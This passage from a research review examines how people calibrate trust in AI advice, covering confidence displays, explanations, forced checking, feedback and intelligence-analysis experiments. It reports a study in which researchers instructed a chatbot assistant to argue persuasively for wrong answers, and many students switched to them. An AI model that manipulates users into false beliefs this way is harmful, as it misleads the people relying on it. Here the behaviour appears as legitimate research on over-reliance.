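Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, occupation, marital status and five other facts. Participants gained five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. Their own predictions were right 65% of the time, and the model's were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Participants then chose between their own prediction and the model's.

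Without confidence scores, participants chose the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The scores had the same effect in groups that had to decide whether to delegate to the model without seeing its prediction. Conditions were favourable, since the scores were well calibrated and participants learned the right answer after every case.

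Yet the scores did not make the final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, so replacing its low-confidence answers with their own would not have helped.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector correctly identifies the vehicle in 95 of 100 clear images and 60 of 100 hazy ones, while an analyst working alone gets 85 and 55 right. If she always accepts the detector's answer, she gets 155 right. If its low confidence scores lead her to judge the hazy images herself, she gets 150, so her results are slightly worse even though her trust is better calibrated. But if intercepts let her correctly identify 75 of the vehicles in the hazy images, the same policy gives 170. A confidence score is most useful to someone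 who has another source of information when the score is low.

People also disagree about what a score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so she would not need to.

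The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. The screenshots showed a confidence label, a percentage, sources alone, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or none of these. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. Warren and colleagues measured only ratings, so they could not tell whether the small difference would have changed anyone's decision.

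More detailed scores may not help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer, to 192 graduates who did not have medical jobs. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words. Everyone could open the model's links or search the web.

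Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Participants accepted about half of the wrong answers whichever display they saw, and none of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. People who saw scores for each reasoning step also checked less. The researchers estimate that they clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt able to judge the answer from the display. The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. The risk for an intelligence service is that analysts rely on a detailed breakdown of a model's confidence instead of opening the source documents.

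### Uncertainty in words and the length of an answer

Language models usually use words to express confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers can judge from an answer's text whether it is right. The 301 American participants each saw answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The models answered between 50% and 63% of the selected questions correctly.

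The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about errors that the probabilities contained.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording of answers from "I am not sure" to "I am sure" and their length from a bare answer of about nine words to a full explanation, typically 64 to 115 words. Participants were more confident in answers that sounded surer and in longer ones, although the longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An analyst might find a page of supporting argument more convincing than one sentence, even if the two are equally likely to be correct.

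Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a remedy using data they already had. They kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that participants had read "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not test the remedy on new people, and it would fail if a model's internal confidence were misleading.

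Small changes in wording can also affect how much people rely on a model's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Intelligence services define "likely" for their own writers, but a model's phrases have no agreed meaning unless its developers have matched them to measured accuracy.

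### Explanations

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment on explanations, which might help a user notice that a system reached its answer for a bad reason. Nine participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact about a person had pushed the model towards its prediction. The chart did not make them choose the model's answer more selectively, but the group was too small to rule out a useful effect.

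They also reinterpret an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which explanations seemed to help. With explanations, people became more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. This improved their results because the AI was right 87% of the time and the people only 51%. With a less accurate system, the same increase in acceptance could have made their results worse.

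Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much effort it takes to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If a detector outlines the launch rail on a vehicle, an analyst can check it in seconds. But if a language model explains why a ministry will delay a vote, she may need a day to check the explanation, and in that time she could have written the assessment herself. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but citations can also increase trust in claims they support only weakly.

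Language models can persuade more people to accept a wrong answer by arguing for it than by just stating it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 420 psychology students first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. On the last question they revisited, every student had originally been right, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI assistant always favoured the wrong answer. When the assistant sent one line naming its answer, 17% of students switched to it, compared with 42% when it could argue in a conversation of up to five minutes.

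The arguments were still somewhat more persuasive when they were true. In the first conversations of two related experiments, assistants that disagreed with a confident student persuaded the student 84% of the time when the assistants were right and 57% when they were wrong. On the questions students felt least sure about, true arguments had no such advantage. People may therefore need to know a subject to find an explanation useful, in which case those who most need help with a finding would be least able to judge the reasons for it.

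### Making people think first

Another approach uses cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt users before they can simply accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

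Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. In the forced-checking groups, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to an answer first and then decide whether to change it. Others had no AI. The results for picking the ingredient were:

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced checking |
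|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Rated the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Rated trust in the AI (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forced checking cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong, and there was no significant gain over all questions. Judging from the averages, participants also made slightly less use of good suggestions. When the AI was right, they answered about 67% of questions correctly, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. For every 100 suggestions, they accepted about four fewer wrong ones and got about four fewer right answers from the good ones. The drop in right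 answers could be chance, but if it is real, forced checking is worthwhile mainly where a false alarm does more harm than a miss, as it might before a strike.

Participants rated the forced-checking systems as more complex, but did not find the task harder. The three interruptions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking benefited most. Their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%, yet they trusted and liked the forced-checking systems less than the simpler ones. A programme that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore reject the version that prevented more errors.

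Forced checking does not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three kinds of forced checking failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people assign to language models, notes evidence that forced checking can worsen automation bias, and that doctors can develop alert fatigue, paying less attention as they receive more warnings.

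A required check can also become a formality. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a system for reviewing research literature in which users must approve the AI's work at set points. After a short trial, 22 of 63 people surveyed (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They were only stating what they would do, and nobody counted the errors they would have missed. But their answers suggest that a log of approvals is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the text.

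### When people with AI do better than either alone

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of scores

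with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.5 means that people with AI scored half a standard deviation higher than the comparison.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (average g of −0.23). AI usually helped people, but in many experiments AI alone would have done better than the two together.

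The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

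This result is evidence against the common assumption that a human reviewer always makes an AI finding safer. If a detector becomes better than analysts at identifying vehicles, letting them overrule it freely could lower accuracy. There may still be good reasons to keep analysts in the review, such as legal responsibility or information that the detector lacks. Results also varied widely around the average. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27), while creative tasks such as writing showed a gain (g = 0.19) that could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference on average.

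Most of those experiments used older AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and read experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

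In the newer experiments, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings come from comparing separate experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain them. Agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. Still, the finding about division of labour suggests an alternative to asking analysts to approve or reject complete answers. For instance, a detector could search every image for vehicles while analysts work out which unit the vehicles belong to.

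### Stated trust and actual reliance

In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students talked to an assistant that had been right in all, half or none of four earlier conversations, but the researchers did not tell them the correct answers. The students had some sense of the difference, rating the reliable assistant as wrong less often than the others (an average of 3.0 compared with 4.0). Yet when the assistant disagreed with them on the final question, it persuaded 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong. A survey would have picked up some awareness of the unreliable assistant's errors, but students still followed its advice about as often.

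People who say they trust an AI more sometimes rely on it more, but they don't necessarily rely on it better. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions about ingredients, but not significantly more of its right ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, found an overall correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. But the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups it compared, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

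Convenience can matter more than trust in whether people use AI. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who doubted AI answers but used them heavily because they were available at any hour and nobody would judge the question. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but a watch officer alone on a night shift might have similar reasons for asking a chatbot instead of waking a specialist.

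People's confidence in their ability to judge AI output may also be a poor guide to how they check it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Their confidence in judging the output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. The accounts were recollections, so some researchers may have done checks they did not mention.

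Decision-makers, by contrast, receive advice from a person who used AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Participants put less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it. The experiment measured ratings after a single low-stakes conversation. If ministers react the same way, an analyst who reports that software caught her error could lose some of their trust, even though the final assessment is right.

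## Experiments on practice, feedback and user control

An analyst who uses a detector every day may learn things about it that a confidence score cannot convey. She sees many of its findings, sometimes hears which were true, and may correct its output or attend training from its developers. These forms of engagement give her different information, and experiments have tested them separately, again mostly on students and online workers. Some make trust more accurate, while others mainly make people more willing to accept the system's output.

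### How beliefs change from one case to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults 30 cases each. Participants checked sentences for grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about photographs, ten cases of each in varying order, with help from one simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs. In each case, participants chose to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. Then they saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

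The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule. Suppose a person holds her starting belief as firmly as if she had already seen n₀ cases. After case t, her belief should change by

(outcome − previous belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. To estimate n₀, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 70%, with the firmness of nine cases, should drop to 63% after a single error.

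On average, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. After ten grammar cases, of which the assistant gets three right, the person in the example should lower her estimate of its accuracy from 70% to about 49%. If she makes only half of each revision, her estimate will still be about 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy. Ten cases are too few to fully correct a firm expectation, and updating too little leaves a larger error.

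*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates behind that average did not change after the participant saw the outcome. The rest changed by nearly the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. This second result excludes every case in which participants failed to react, so it does not prove that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. Some participants may also have left the slider where it was because they were bored or had changed their minds only slightly.

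Some participants never moved the slider in 30 cases, although the outcomes they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. Their final estimates of the assistant's accuracy were off by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for the others. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing whether a running summary of a system's performance might shift beliefs that individual outcomes do not.

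Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. Some carry-over is defensible when one system does both jobs, since a developer who tested one function carelessly may have neglected the others. But the assistant succeeded nine times in ten on the photographs and only three times in ten on the grammar task, so its performance on the first was a poor guide to the second. An analyst who likes a chatbot's summaries could likewise overestimate its translations. Participants who scored higher on a scale of AI literacy also expected higher accuracy before they had seen any answers.

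In this experiment, people's reliance on the assistant followed their belief in it. Among people equally confident in themselves, a rise in that belief from 40% to 80% went with roughly double the odds of letting the assistant answer. Among people with the same belief about the assistant, the same rise in self-confidence went with roughly half the odds. These are correlations, but they contrast with the behavior of the students who sensed that an assistant was often wrong and followed it anyway. Biswas and colleagues showed their participants the right answers, which those students never saw. They also made participants state a percentage after every case, which may have prompted participants to act on it.

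### Practice without outcomes

People who use a system without learning how well it did can become more confident in it and in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, with advice from GPT-4. The researchers had deleted a key planning step from the advice for each event.

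In their first study, 200 participants could choose whether to see the advice. Those who asked for it ended up more confident in the AI, and those who declined ended up more confident in themselves. Because people who ask for advice may differ from those who don't, the researchers then randomly assigned another 300 participants to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised participants' confidence in both the AI and their own planning.

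Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, since people who took the advice wrote more detailed plans. But they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. An analyst could likewise use a summarising tool every day without noticing what it leaves out.

People may learn very little from repeated AI use alone. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from images whether people were over 21, with AI recommendations but no feedback. On average, they showed no learning over time. Many people also start with high expectations of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants who had no information about performance estimated how many of 12 trivia questions they and either another person or an AI system would answer correctly. They expected the AI to do much better than other people. If nothing contradicts such a belief,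 people could still hold it after months of use.

### Immediate, partial and delayed feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* directly compares students who learned the right answer after each conversation with an assistant and students who did not. The students discussed five questions, and the table shows how often they adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with them on the last one.

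| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Unsure students, with feedback | Unsure students, no feedback | Confident students, with feedback | Confident students, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The results for unsure students come from two separate experiments, so differences between the groups could have contributed to them. For the confident students, the researchers assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. Students' reliance reflected the assistant's record only when they received feedback, and it did so after just four conversations. Even so, 61% of the unsure students who had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row let it persuade them a fifth time.

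Feedback also made students more likely to accept a wrong answer. On the fifth and last question, the confident students all had the right answer and the assistant was always wrong. When the assistant had been right on all four earlier questions, 67% of the confident students with feedback accepted its wrong answer, compared with 38% of those without it. Those with feedback had good reason to trust the assistant, but they could not tell from its overall record that it would be wrong on the fifth question. Similarly, an operator can learn from outcome feedback how often a detector is right and still be unprepared for the first launcher under a new kind of netting.

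Students also could not tell from the outcomes why the assistant failed. In one of the experiments, students who received feedback and whose assistant was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for wrong answers. An operator who sees a run of bad findings may likewise be unable to tell a poor model from one that an opponent has tampered with.

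Feedback can raise reliance too. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 online participants to estimate the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants then saw the forecast of a model with about 79% accuracy and could revise their own. Some learned what each couple had decided before they went on to the next. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

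weight of advice = (initial − final) / (initial − AI forecast)

Suppose a participant's first estimate is 40% and the model's estimate is 80%. If she settles on 60%, the weight is 0.5. If she goes past the model's estimate to 90%, the weight is 1.25, which the researchers call overshooting. If she moves away from it to 30%, the weight is −0.25, which they call contradicting.

People who learned the outcomes gave the model more weight on average, which was reasonable because it predicted better than they did. Yet their accuracy improved only a little, and significantly in just one of two experiments. Feedback also made reactions more extreme. Overshooting rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of revisions, and contradicting from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the model and done worse as a result tended to go against it afterwards.

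A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. If a well-calibrated model gives couples a 30% chance of wanting a second date, about three in ten will want one, and the model will not have been wrong about them. Similarly, if a system calls a border crossing "unlikely" and troops then cross, the analyst learns something about the system, but much less than she would from the outcomes of 50 such forecasts. The outcome of a detection is easier to interpret, because a vehicle either was a launcher or was not.

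When people rarely learn whether a model was right, they look for other ways to judge it. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people with limited feedback judged a model by how often it agreed with them. This can make a model seem worse or better than it is. Suppose an analyst and a detector are each right about 80% of vehicles. If they make their mistakes independently, they will agree 68% of the time, so the detector will seem less accurate than it is. If they make the same mistakes because the same decoys fool them, they will agree every time, and the detector will seem perfect. None of these experiments reported outcomes to participants as selectively as intelligence work often does.

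Telling people how accurate a system is can partly make up for a lack of feedback on outcomes. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people who tried to spot artificial faces did better when they knew the AI's accuracy than when they had to work it out by watching it. People agreed slightly more with a model that was right 60% of the time if the researchers claimed 90%, but they still agreed more with the better model when the researchers understated its accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign that people recognise good performance for themselves, but anyone who judges faces reasonably well alone will also agree more often with a more accurate model. Developers' test results could therefore be useful to analysts who rarely learn outcomes, provided the test cases resemble the analysts' own.

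When feedback is delayed, people may not know which decision to correct. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play six rounds of a naval game. Each minute, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's, with one AI adviser for each job. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and in batches, but players scored better if they sent them late and gradually. After a poor result, many players left their defence roughly as it was and delayed their attacks instead, which mattered less.

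The experiment had no group that was told immediately which decisions were bad, so it cannot show how much of the confusion came from delay. Players could also watch a running score, so they knew they were losing but not why. Intelligence teams are often in the same position. If a raid finds an empty building, the error may have come from a detection, a translation, a summary or the analyst who combined them, and the team may blame the tool it already disliked. Checking each component's findings separately would give more useful feedback than the result of the raid.

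### Reactions to visible mistakes

People often react more strongly to an AI system's failures than to its successes, but this is not always a bias. If an analyst believes that a detector is right with probability p, Bayes' rule makes her belief fall in proportion to p after an error and rise in proportion to 1 − p after a success. The number of successes needed to undo one error is therefore

p / (1 − p)

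If an analyst believes a detector is right 80% of the time, it takes four correct findings to restore that belief after one mistake. It takes 19 if she believes the detector is right 95% of the time, and 99 if she believes it is right 99% of the time. These numbers don't depend on how firmly she held her starting belief. An analyst who is still wary of an excellent detector two weeks after a bad mistake may be reading the evidence correctly.

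People overreact when they give up a system that is still better than the alternative. Suppose the analyst is right 80% of the time on her own and believes, as firmly as if she had seen 20 cases, that the detector is right 90% of the time. One error should lower her estimate to about 86%, which is still above her own 80%. Dietvorst and colleagues called this behaviour algorithm aversion in 2015. Biswas and colleagues summarise that work as showing that a few visible errors can reduce trust more than Bayes' rule allows and lead people to abandon superior algorithms.

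Later experiments show a gentler decline. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the researchers also tracked the first four conversations of the unsure students who received feedback. When the assistant disagreed with a student, its success rate rose from 80% to 95% if it was always right, and fell from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time. Even when it was always wrong, the rate fell only from 56% to 35%. These assistants could argue for their answers, which may have softened the effect of their failures. Chatbots might therefore lose trust more slowly than the plain forecasting algorithms in older research, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

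Early mistakes may matter more than later ones. Parakh and Feigh cite a study in which people relied on an AI system more, and were more prone to automation bias, when the first suggestion they saw was correct than when it was wrong. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their estimates in about 37% of the first three cases of a task and in 29% to 33% of later ones. A developer who opens a demonstration with a series of successes could therefore lead operators to trust the system too much for some time. Choosing the cases at random would give operators a fairer first impression.

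Researchers who study trust repair usually recommend that a system explain or correct its mistake to regain people's trust after a failure. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that compares a running estimate of the user's trust, based on ratings and on which answers the user accepts, with a running estimate of the system's trustworthiness. Over 15 sessions, corrections narrowed the gap between the two estimates in all six cases in which the user trusted the system too much. But an observer supplied the evidence about trustworthiness by hand, and the gap can shrink when the observer's rating rises, even if the user's trust stays the same, so the six cases are weak evidence that users' judgment improved.

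Restoring trust is also not a good goal in itself. If developers explain a missed launcher convincingly but leave the model unchanged, the detector is just as likely to miss the next one. Operators have grounds to trust the detector as they did before if the developers repair the fault and test the repaired version on new images of the same kind.

### Learning where a system fails

A perfect record could not warn students about the one wrong answer, but training on the kinds of cases a system gets wrong might. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to prepare such training automatically. They first record how people answer alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer. An algorithm then converts the images or questions into points in a mathematical space, where similar cases lie close together,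 and searches for groups of cases in which people should change their habits. For each group, it calculates

gain = Σ (loss under users' present habit − loss under the new rule)

The sum runs over the cases in the group. The loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A language model describes the group in words, then revises its description after comparing it with similar cases outside the group and dissimilar ones inside. Users then study the resulting rules with examples.

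Suppose a detector gets 60 of 100 vehicles right in snowy woodland. Analysts would get 75 right on their own, but they always accept the detector's answer. The rule "in snowy woodland, use your own judgment" then has a gain of 15 correct answers. A rule to accept the detector's answer over desert might be equally sound, but it would gain nothing if analysts already do so. The method therefore uses training time to correct the mistakes people make rather than to explain the whole system.

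Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on people who looked for traffic lights in noisy road images with an AI's help, and it raised their accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. All participants had already seen the average accuracy of people and of the AI, so the rules helped beyond any benefit from knowing those averages. But on multiple-choice exam questions, the training had no effect, and displaying the rules as recommendations without training made people less accurate. This may be because users can see at a glance that an image is dark or blurred but may not notice that an exam question is of a type the AI gets wrong. If so, this kind of training should work better for detections than for written judgments.

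Asking users to find the pattern themselves is less dependable. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants studied an AI's mistakes and wrote their own descriptions of where it failed. Only half of the descriptions were accurate. The participants who wrote accurate ones did significantly better afterwards, although they may have been more able to begin with.

The rules describe kinds of cases, so users can apply them to images they have never seen. But the rules, like a track record, can become outdated when the model, the terrain or the enemy's camouflage changes. Developers must also measure the model's accuracy on images it did not train on, or they will overestimate it and teach users to accept the model's output too often.

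### Correcting and adjusting the output

Many programmes ask users to correct a system's errors so that developers can improve it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested how this affects users. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 images in which a simulated detector had drawn boxes around human faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong. Everyone saw 18 flawed images, but accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

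The system's overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but people who made corrections trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. They were no better at noticing whether it had improved. The researchers suggest that the effort of redrawing boxes made the errors more memorable. The correcting group also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds, which may have irritated them. A unit that asks its most conscientious analysts to report mistakes might find that they come to trust the detector least, without having learned more about where it fails.

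By contrast, Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Honeycutt and colleagues cite this result and note that their own participants had no choice about making corrections. Whether people can choose to make an adjustment may affect whether it feels like control or work.

Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's output can change their willingness to use it far more than it changes the output's accuracy. Suppose analysts estimate the number of vehicles at a depot and may alter the system's figure by at most 2. If the system is off by 25 on average, even perfect adjustments will leave an average error of at least 23. If the analysts alone are off by only 20, persuading them to use the system makes the estimates worse. But if the system is off by 15, even the worst adjustments leave an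 average error of at most 17, so the same increase in use makes the estimates better. Permission to adjust could raise acceptance equally in both cases, so higher acceptance is not evidence that the system is accurate enough to justify using it.

User control can improve the findings if users have information the system lacks and enough freedom to use it. An analyst who has read an intercept about a decoy site should be able to relabel the vehicles there, not just lower their scores by a point. The unit has to compare both the original and the altered findings with the truth to find out whether such changes help.

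A unit that wants better-calibrated trust should therefore give priority to showing analysts outcomes and teaching them the detector's known failures. It could have analysts judge a random sample of local images, show them the right answers, and keep a separate tally for each terrain. It could then teach them the conditions in which the detector does badly and test them on new images, counting how many wrong findings they accept and how many right ones they reject. The evidence is firmer for outcome feedback, because failure training worked on only one of the two tasks that Mozannar and colleagues tried. Ordinary practice and the option to adjust results may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as speed or morale, but greater use or higher satisfaction would not show that analysts had become better at judging the detector.

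## Experiments on intelligence and security tasks

A few researchers have tested AI advice on professional analysts and security officers, or on members of the public given a military task. Most of these experiments are small and none used a current language model, so they are better evidence of how people react to AI advice in general than of how analysts use chatbots.

### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of an adviser. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either highly competent or less so.

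People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants' decisions also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

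A short introductory course might therefore make a sceptical officer over-reliant on AI. But the researchers measured people's experience with AI rather than assigning it, so those who had sought out AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. To find out what a course does, an armed service would have to randomly choose who takes it and then test everyone on the same images.

### Feeling like an expert

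The most detailed experiments are in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph for the US government's National Intelligence University. Hood worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. He ran two experiments with online workers and two with intelligence staff.

The online workers played film executives who looked at posters for invented films and decided whether to begin or cancel production, with advice from a simulated AI called Artemis. Hood meant this to resemble an analyst's decision to accept or reject an intelligence product. The "correct" choice was the one most people had made in an earlier test, and participants gained or lost five cents for each decision.

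Hood made some participants feel like experts by giving them tips that helped with a test they then took. The others took the test after reading tips that didn't help. On average, the first group rated their expertise at 5.1 out of 7, and the second rated theirs at 1.6. Hood also varied whether Artemis gave its advice in words (a film was "likely" to do well) or numbers (the probability was 75%). The format stayed the same from the practice round to the real one for some participants and changed for others.

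The table shows the average number of recommendations each group accepted. The first experiment had 103 participants, and Artemis always recommended going ahead. The second had 157, and Artemis sometimes recommended cancelling.

| Group | First experiment, same format | First experiment, new format | Second experiment, same format | Second experiment, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt expert | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
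| Felt inexpert | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

People who felt inexpert accepted more advice when the format changed, while those who felt expert hardly reacted. This difference in reaction narrowly missed statistical significance in the first experiment (p = 0.07) and narrowly reached it in the second (p = 0.046). Hood had expected a changed format to look like a fault and discourage people from accepting advice. He suggests that people who doubted their own ability relied more on Artemis when the task became less familiar.

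This does not mean that novices are more credulous in general. In the second experiment, participants who felt inexpert accepted less advice than the others when the format stayed the same, and changing the format only raised their acceptance to about the others' level. The extra acceptance was not necessarily over-reliance either, because the films did not exist and no decision about them could be right or wrong in the ordinary sense. The "experts" had only done well on a rigged test, which Hood acknowledges is very different from years of study.

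The experiments support an easy precaution for developers, which is to show a detector's confidence in the same format during training and on the job. If trainees see the word "likely" and then see "0.75" on their first night shift, some may accept more of the detector's findings for no good reason.

### Detailed output and a choice of format

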